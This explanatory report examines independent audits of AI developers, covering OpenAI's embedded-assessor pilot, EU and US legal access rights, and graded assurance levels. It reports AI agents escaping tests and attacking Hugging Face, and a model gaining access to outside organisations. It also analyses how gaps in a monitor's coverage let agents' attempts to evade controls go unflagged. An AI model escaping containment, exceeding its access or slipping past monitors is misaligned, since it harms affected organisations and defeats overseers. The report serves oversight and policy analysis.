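If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. A committee that doesn't report to the people who refused a request is a much better judge of the dispute than they are.

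The pilot lasts only six weeks, however, so Transluce could win a dispute and have too little time left to use the records. If each of the three stages took a week, half the pilot would be over before the records arrived. An agreement can prevent this by setting a deadline of a few days for each decision, or by extending the assessment for as long as a dispute lasts. The process Transluce describes involves nobody outside the OpenAI organisation. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, though few people have both the technical knowledge and no ties to any AI company.

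### Whether the next invitation depends on goodwill

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the second agreement. This can affect the report even if nobody makes a threat, because a writer choosing between "weak" and "could be stronger" knows that OpenAI will decide what she can see in the next assessment.

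METR has admitted to the same pressure. Disclosing it helps readers, but a contract could reduce the pressure. The parties would agree the terms of the second assessment before the first one began, and the company could cancel only for a breach of security or confidentiality. The forum goes further in its conditions and asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

An embedded assessor also relies on the goodwill of the company's employees. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation or other safety projects. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for that investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the way OpenAI handled the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside organisations.

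Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its three authors have an obvious grievance. It came before the November agreements, so it doesn't address their terms. But an employee who believed colleagues had lost their jobs over contact with outsiders would be careful about what she told an assessor, whatever the contract allowed. A written rule that staff may answer an assessor's questions without risking their jobs would help.

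### Apollo's complaint about its access

The wording of Apollo's agreement became a public issue within three weeks. Reports on 4 and 5 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot originated in a social media post by Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research. According to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), Meinke wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

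In November, OpenAI had promised Apollo access for the first of two stages to "selected public and unreleased models", "relevant training data", records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them. The word "selected" sets no minimum, although the promise sounds much broader than access to one part of one model's training.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give. He said the company was disappointed by what he considered an attempt to influence a decision during talks. Chen was talking about initial access and Meinke about the full scope, so OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later, while Apollo thought it would get nothing more. As Faisal quotes him, Chen didn't say how much more access Apollo would get. Talks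 were continuing on 5 December.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. Its memo, which Faisal quotes, says that the access is less than OpenAI promised in November and is "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". By Meinke's description, this is clearly true of at least one claim, that training did not reward subversion. To show this, an assessor has to look at all the training that could have rewarded it. If a company's models go through 20 stages of training and two reward subversion, an assessor who sees one stage chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing both. An honest report from Apollo could still state a firm conclusion about the part of the training it saw.

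EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports that Apollo had earlier said the pilot's terms did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. As Apollo sees it, the December complaint was therefore about a further narrowing of access.

The dispute also tests Apollo's right to describe the limits of its work. The public knows about the disagreement because Meinke wrote about it, and OpenAI responded by objecting to the timing. If publicly describing a restriction makes the company less willing to relax it, an assessor may wait to disclose it until the final report, when it is too late to fix anything. An agreement could avoid this by requiring both sides to publish a short statement of the access granted at the start of the work and whenever the access changes.

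### Whether to accept limited terms

Transluce describes its pilot as a first step and says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It accepted the terms because its staff will see internal information that outside evaluators generally haven't had, and because it hopes to learn from the pilot before the larger assessment. Apollo had already argued that testing finished models is not enough, and even restricted access to training would let Apollo examine something new. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but most of those tests were of models approaching release.

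Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up and the assessors are credible, but says it falls short of what Altman pledged. OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz says OpenAI seems to be backing away from that pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

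A weak agreement can do harm if the company gets more credit for it than the assessor's evidence justifies. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted government-led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. This gives OpenAI a reason to advertise the assessors' presence, even if they can't answer the questions they came to investigate.

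Limited access seems worth accepting if the assessor can publish what she asked for and didn't get, because readers can then judge how much to trust her conclusions. If she can't publish this, she would do better to refuse, because her name on the report would suggest a thorough examination and she would have no way to correct that impression.

Anthropic also said it would set up an embedded programme, and it made its pledge before OpenAI. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. This outside assessment changed the public discussion, but its usefulness doesn't prove that METR had employee-level access, and readers should judge Anthropic's terms in the same way as OpenAI's.

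### A checklist for reading an audit report

Suppose Transluce reports next year that OpenAI's tests reliably detect deception. This finding could apply only to released models, because of the restriction on publishing, and might apply only to the tests OpenAI chose to share. The conclusion would be stronger if the report added that OpenAI granted every request for more access. If OpenAI refused half of the requests, the conclusion might still be correct, but readers should check which ones were refused before relying on it.

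The same approach works for any report by an invited auditor. If the report leaves one of these questions unanswered, the safest assumption is the answer that gives the company more control.

1. Who chose the questions, and which ones did the company rule out?
2. Did the auditor examine the same version of the system that her conclusion is about?
3. How much of the relevant material did she see (tests, records, training runs), and who selected it?
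4. Could she speak to employees in private, including those the company hadn't suggested?
5. Did the company approve her staff, and did it reject anyone?
6. Who paid for her time and her computing, and does she have other business with the company?
7. On what grounds could the company remove material, and does she say how the removals affected each conclusion?
8. Were there any results she could not publish whatever she found?
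9. Which requests for further access did the company refuse, and how long did it take to decide?
10. Was she hoping for another invitation while she wrote the report?
11. Who received the unredacted version, and what has the company done about the findings since?

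## Legal rights to data and systems

If OpenAI refuses to give Transluce a document, Transluce can publish the refusal but can't make the company hand the document over. New York's hiring law also gives outsiders no right to the records, though it requires employers to commission audits. Where the law does grant a right to information, the company can object only on certain grounds, and a regulator or judge decides whether the objection is valid.

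Three routes of this kind already exist.

| Route | Who gets access | To what | How fast | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines | About five months if the platform objects once | How it extracts and documents the data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents and general-purpose AI models | By a deadline the Commission sets for each request | Its written answers, which come from its own records |
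| Disclosure in a lawsuit | The opposing side's lawyers and experts | Evidence relevant to the case | Often years after the case begins | Retrieving the records and removing personal details, under a judge's supervision |

### A researcher's request under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties, including the data access required by Article 40, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors therefore can't use Article 40 to get access to a hiring tool, even one that rejects a large number of applicants.

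Under Article 40, regulators can demand data to check that a platform is obeying the law, and can make it explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms (the Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Researchers have two separate rights, which the European Commission (2025) sets out in its guidance. One covers data that anyone can see on the platform, and is open to nonprofit groups as well as academics. The other covers internal data and has stricter conditions.

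Suppose a university researcher suspects that a video platform recommends self-harm videos to teenagers more often than to adults. To find out how often it recommends these videos to real teenagers, she needs the platform's records of what it showed them, because she can't measure this with test accounts. She therefore has to use the second right.

She applies through an online portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains the process in Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters. She can also apply to the coordinator in her own country, which makes a first assessment, but the coordinator in the platform's home country takes the final decision. She has to show that she:

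- works with a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests
- has disclosed who is paying for the research
- can keep the data secure and protect people's privacy
- needs this particular data, for this period, to study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one
- will publish the results free of charge

"Systemic risk" in the Act covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, so her project should qualify. A freelance journalist with the same question would probably fail the first condition.

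The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the details of the procedure. Its examples of data that researchers might request include individual users' viewing histories, the data behind personalised recommendations, records of content moderation and the results of tests on new features. A researcher could therefore ask for the kind of information missing from the dispute over Facebook's 2020 election study, where outsiders didn't know when the company had changed its algorithm.

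A researcher can only ask for data she has some reason to think exists. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, notes that the delegated act makes platforms publish information to support requests, including an overview of the data they hold. The platforms write these overviews themselves, so a vague entry could hide a useful dataset.

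### Objections and the timetable

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a "reasoned request", which is a binding demand for access by a certain date. The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change, on one of two grounds:

1. It doesn't have the data.
2. Giving access would create a significant security weakness or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets.

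A platform can't refuse on these grounds without proposing another way to provide the data, or other data that would answer the researcher's question. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

80 working days ≈ 16 weeks = 112 days

112 + 15 + 15 = 142 days

If the platform objects once, an application could take nearly five months before the platform has to supply any data. Public holidays and the time the coordinator allows for preparing the data would add to this. The platform can also ask for mediation if its objection is rejected. Five months is reasonable for a study of teenagers' feeds over several years, but far too long for an auditor who wants to examine an election before people vote.

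For sensitive data, the coordinator can require the researcher to work inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that she can't copy the data out of. A correction to the delegated act, published by the Council of the EU, requires the operator to give each researcher an individual login, keep logs of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The logs help catch misuse of personal data, but they could also show a platform what a researcher is looking for if the platform runs the environment.

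A legal right to data doesn't guarantee that the data is complete. The platform still extracts the records, so an error like the one in Facebook's Social Science One dataset could happen again. The researcher would therefore need the same cross-checks as any other auditor.

### The yearly audits that platforms pay for

Article 37 of the same Act requires each very large platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The platform chooses the auditing firm, which checks whether the platform has met its obligations under the Act. In a study under Article 40, by contrast, the researcher chooses the question and the platform has no say in selecting the researcher.

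Auditors under Article 37 have some advantages over the researcher. The platform must give them all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions. They also don't have to wait for a regulator to approve each request. If their opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to report how it will carry out their recommendations or explain why it won't.

The Act tries to limit the conflict of interest that arises when platforms choose and pay their own auditors. An auditing firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But a firm that hopes to keep the job for those ten years still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving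 it, but may remove confidential information first.

### How researchers have fared

Researchers had trouble getting even public data before the delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025. That month the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. (A preliminary finding lets a company answer the case against it, and does not establish that it broke the law.)

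Researchers have been able to request internal data for a shorter time. A researcher who applied on the first possible day could have waited until late February 2026 for the coordinator's decision, or until about the end of March if the platform objected. The first projects to use this data have therefore had only a few months to produce results.

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data, misleading users with its paid blue checkmark, and keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports the Commission's finding that researchers could no longer collect the data independently,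 and that X's own procedure for providing it was full of obstacles.

X's terms prohibit scraping. An American researcher who scrapes X anyway depends on a sympathetic judge or a voluntary safe harbour for protection, while in Europe the Commission has treated obstructing qualified researchers as an offence by the platform.

The decision came almost two years after the investigation opened in December 2023. X then had 90 working days, until roughly April 2026, to deal with the breaches concerning researchers and advertisements. It has appealed to the EU's General Court. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, but a company that expects to win has little reason to do more than the minimum while it waits. A right that takes this long to enforce may be of little use to a researcher whose funding lasts two years.

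### The Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies use to build chatbots. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including hiring tools.

The milder power, in Article 91 of the EU AI Act, lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must explain its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may write the answers, but the company remains responsible for them.

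The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the Commission to test the model if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk from one of the most powerful models. The Commission can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts.

Article 92 refers only to access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left it unclear how much a company had to provide. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during use. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" and can go beyond them. This is a legal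 version of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, but the Commission decides what it covers.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. Without seeing the test queries, the company will find it harder to prepare for them or give them special answers. But the company still sets up the system being tested and might configure it differently from the public one, so the evaluators would need to compare the two.

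Experts come from an open call, a standing list or the Act's own panel of scientists. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the past 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify anyone. But the organisations that know most about examining unreleased models, such as METR and Apollo, gained that experience through agreements with the developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence from the industry.

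A company may object in writing to an expert, but it has no veto. This is a clear improvement on the OpenAI pilot, in which OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends.

The public may see little of the result, because the experts have to keep confidential information secret and the Commission generally can't disclose business secrets from its proceedings. Outsiders could therefore learn more from an embedded assessor with weaker access but a right to publish than from an official evaluation. But the Commission can act on what it finds. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the July regulation lets it keep a model off the market in urgent cases before formal proceedings begin.

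### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this duty. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

The Code asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. After release, signatories should also give such evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. An evaluator can use that last version to find out why a chatbot refused a dangerous request.

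A company can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and didn't find one. The second exception is awkward because the company has some control over whether anyone suitable applies. An evaluator might turn down a project that offered two weeks and no right to publish.

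At least for now, the company also decides which evaluators count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan by the AI Office to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission presented the plan to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on their comments in October. A public score would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly but inexperienced firm and call the result an independent evaluation.

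The AI Office has since turned to embedded assessors. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027. The proposed questions include when a company may redact or delay a report, how the report should indicate redactions, and whether evaluators can publish a list of the access they were refused. OpenAI and its assessors have had to negotiate these terms one contract at a time. The workshop will create no obligations, but its conclusions could influence what the AI Office accepts as a proper outside evaluation.

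### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. MLex (2026) reported that it contacted more than 30 companies. That is a large number for the enforcing unit, which had 36 people according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

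OpenAI and Anthropic received closer attention because of that summer's escapes. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they also covered external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

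By late November the Commission had asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Only the companies can answer the first question. If OpenAI reported six incidents, the Commission could compare this with public reports and complaints from victims, but it would need the internal logs to find a seventh that nobody outside the company had noticed.

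In an open letter to EU leaders, described in the same newsletter, several campaign groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding rules rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Article 92 already gives the EU the legal power to do so, but it may not have enough people with the skill to use that power.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office was still working from documents. By contrast, METR and Redwood's investigators were reading transcripts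 inside OpenAI within weeks, but they could see only what OpenAI had agreed to show them.

### Whether the AI Act covers escaped test models

The Commission may also lack the authority to investigate these incidents. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and most of them ran on the unreleased research model.

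Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, thinks the exemption clearly applies. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

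An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission has also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market.

Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. Supporters of the Commission's view can cite this sentence, but it seems to fit the case poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a trial that gathers data about a system in its intended use, and nobody at OpenAI planned to try out its agents on Hugging Face.

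The argument about internal use is more promising. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, internal or external. It admits that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because the Act refers to "placing on the market" those models but not to putting them into service. The Act's introductory text also says that its duties shouldn't apply to a model used only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might fail that test, while one that only ever took examinations would probably pass.

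On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better case about the unreleased model. His case is weaker for the other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market by July. The Commission could avoid the problem by investigating the company's released models. If OpenAI's methods for containing agents failed in a test, the failure is relevant to whether it has properly assessed the risks of the models it sells.

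Critics of the exemption worry about the precedent it sets. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told MLex that the Act can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

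If the exemption covers everything a company does with a model before release, the Commission's strongest right of access will apply only to models that outsiders can already query.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge settles disputes. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations have brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for real users. OpenAI had accused the Times of using contrived prompts to produce the examples in its complaint, an objection that companies also make to test accounts. Records of ordinary conversations could show whether OpenAI was right.

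The first problem was preserving the evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations under the order ended in September.

The newspapers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI argued that 20 million would be enough. The newspapers accepted the smaller sample, which came from consumer accounts between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing information that could identify people.

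OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. People tell ChatGPT about their health, marriages and work, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Someone who describes a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job may be easy to identify. The users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object.

Wang answered that the users were protected in several ways. OpenAI had to produce only a small sample of the tens of billions of conversations it held, it would remove identifying details first, and a court order restricted who could read the sample and for what purpose. She also held that conversations without newspaper content were relevant, because they bore on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Including them also matters statistically, because nobody can calculate how common copying is from the suspicious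 conversations alone.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, just over two years after the Times sued. OpenAI had argued that the court should have chosen the method that intruded least on users' privacy, but Stein said the law didn't require this. He also distinguished the conversations from secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. Few of those users, however, can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read the messages.

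A random sample of this size is useful for studying rare behaviour. If ChatGPT did something in one of every million conversations, the sample would contain about 20 examples. The sample could in principle support an independent estimate of how often people discussed suicide with ChatGPT, which outsiders have never been able to make. But the lawyers and experts who receive the conversations may use them only for the copyright case, and a researcher who studies mental health has no right to see them. The conversations also end almost a year before OpenAI announced its improvements in October 2025.

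OpenAI also kept some control over the evidence, since it held the full collection and removed the identifying details. If removing them also broke the link between one person's conversations, an expert could count conversations but not users. The check with known cases is much less helpful here. The sample of 20 million was drawn from at least 10 billion conversations, so it contains at most 0.2% of them. If the newspapers knew of 1,000 real conversations from the right period, they should expect to find at most two in the sample, and finding none would prove very little.

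Disclosure can also leave gaps, like the missing ages in the Workday data. A court can order disclosure only once a case has progressed far enough, and only on matters relevant to the claims. Anyone who suspects a problem but hasn't yet found a person it harmed can't get data this way.

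## Required audits and graded levels of access

A law can require yearly audits even if no one has been harmed. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. California and New York had already passed laws on these companies' safety practices (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but neither state requires an audit.

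A law requiring audits helps an auditor most if it gives her access that the company can't withhold. Several American measures from 2026 aim to make audits routine, but most of them let the company decide how much access to give.

### What Illinois requires

The audit duty begins in January 2028 and applies to what the law calls a "large frontier developer". According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A company that built an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 calculations would not need an audit.

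The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, doesn't define "financial interest". It is therefore unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR has accepted from OpenAI, would disqualify an auditor.

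The audit checks whether the company has obeyed the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The main rule requires the company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the risks of internal deployment, but the company decides how strict to be on each. If the company promises to test every new model for a week and does so, it passes on that point even if a week is far too short.

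### What an Illinois auditor could see

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. No other American measure described here gives an auditor as much access. But the Senate's text doesn't specify who decides what is necessary if the auditor and the company disagree. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so an auditor can't sue under it to get a document. The auditor's report must describe the information she reviewed, but it doesn't have to list what the company refused to show her.

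The right also covers "materials" but doesn't mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He thinks an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. The Illinois law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal officials or to certain colleagues, but not those who report it to the auditor.

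The company may require an auditor to work on its premises and may forbid her to copy documents or take notes. These rules make leaks less likely, but if she classified 5,000 transcripts, she might be unable to recheck her count after leaving the building or show anyone else how she reached it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy, so the company and the audit firm may be the only ones who read the whole report.

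### Measures in other states

The California and New York laws require developers to say how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy commitment, and a company could presumably comply by describing very little outside assessment.

California also passed two measures on AI auditors, summarised in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. As the coalition describes them, neither law requires companies to hire an auditor.

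SB 813 seems to have weakened on its way to the governor. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety.

The ban on unregistered audits could hinder journalists and academics who test systems uninvited, depending on how the law defines an audit. The legislature's analysis of an earlier draft of the companion bill, California Assembly's *SB 813*, seems to define an auditor as someone who works on behalf of another party. That definition would not cover most uninvited auditors.

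Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state might license auditors. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

Federal proposals range more widely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists certification by private auditors, a single independent testing body, and a government body that would approve AI systems before release. Government approval would probably give the strongest access, because a company that refused to show its model couldn't release it. But the White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary pre-release framework for the most capable models.

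### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

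The accord isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered.

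In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The companies' minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so an auditor who starts on time may have nothing to measure the company against for the first month.

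The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a statement that the auditor will "monitor model safety". The deadlines it reports include no minimum level of access. OpenAI already counts its embedded assessments towards the accord, although the assessors' access is limited.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the company can't withhold | What the public sees |
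|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds, from 2028 | The company | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report |
| California and New York safety laws | Nobody | The company, if it wants an audit | Nothing | The developer's account of how it uses outside assessors |
| California's auditor laws and Virginia's study | Nobody | The company, if it wants an audit | Nothing | No audit report required |
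| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | The company | Nothing | No audit report promised in the December deadlines |

The accord could still matter legally. Its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, and the Illinois law lets a developer follow federal rules instead if a state agency has judged them equivalent. Those rules would have to include audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's. A federal law based on the accord might qualify, though a voluntary promise probably wouldn't. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard.

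### Four levels of assurance

Readers cannot tell from any of these measures how much they can conclude from an audit. Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in their January 2026 report, with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company tells her | How that system behaves, if the company's information is correct | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum |
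| AAL-2 | Uses more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole | How well the company manages its risks, with fewer assumptions | The near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | That the company has not deceived her about anything important | Not yet feasible |

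Auditors should get more access at higher assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues mention access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. Audits also become longer, from a time-limited audit at AAL-1 to a continuous one at AAL-4.

The report proposes that auditors look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also examine the whole organisation, including internal deployment, because a test of one component may reveal little about the rest.

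Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire. For example, a finding about a safety filter would lapse when the company replaced the filter. They suggest periodic deep reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of everything that changes quickly. Illinois requires one audit a year, so a company that rebuilt its safeguards in February could still display January's report in December.

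Some of the best outside work has since moved beyond AAL-1. METR's assessment of four companies in early 2026 looked at the companies' practices as well as their models, which fits the description of AAL-2. But METR still had to take much of its information on trust, so the assessment probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

### One claim at each level

A company might claim, "Our monitor watches all the AI agents working inside the company and flags 95% of their attempts to get around our controls."

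At AAL-1, the auditor might get a copy of the monitor for three weeks. If she stages 200 attempts and it flags 190, she can conclude that this copy flags roughly 91% to 97% of attempts like hers. But she has to take the company's word that its staff use the same monitor and that it covers every agent.

At AAL-2, the auditor reads the live monitor's settings and logs and interviews the engineers who run it. Suppose she learns that 10% of the agents' work goes through older tools that the monitor doesn't cover.

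Share of attempts flagged: 90% × 95% ≈ 86%

This assumes that agents misbehave equally often in both kinds of tool. The claim is false, although everything she found at AAL-1 was correct. She still relies on the company's own list of its tools.

At AAL-3, she could compare that list with records the company didn't prepare for her, such as how much computing power its agents used. If the listed tools account for only 94% of that computing power, she could ask what the other 6% was used for.

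At AAL-4, an auditor would also know if someone switched off the monitor between her visits, altered the logs or ran agents in a data centre that the company hadn't mentioned. Nobody can yet do this for a whole company.

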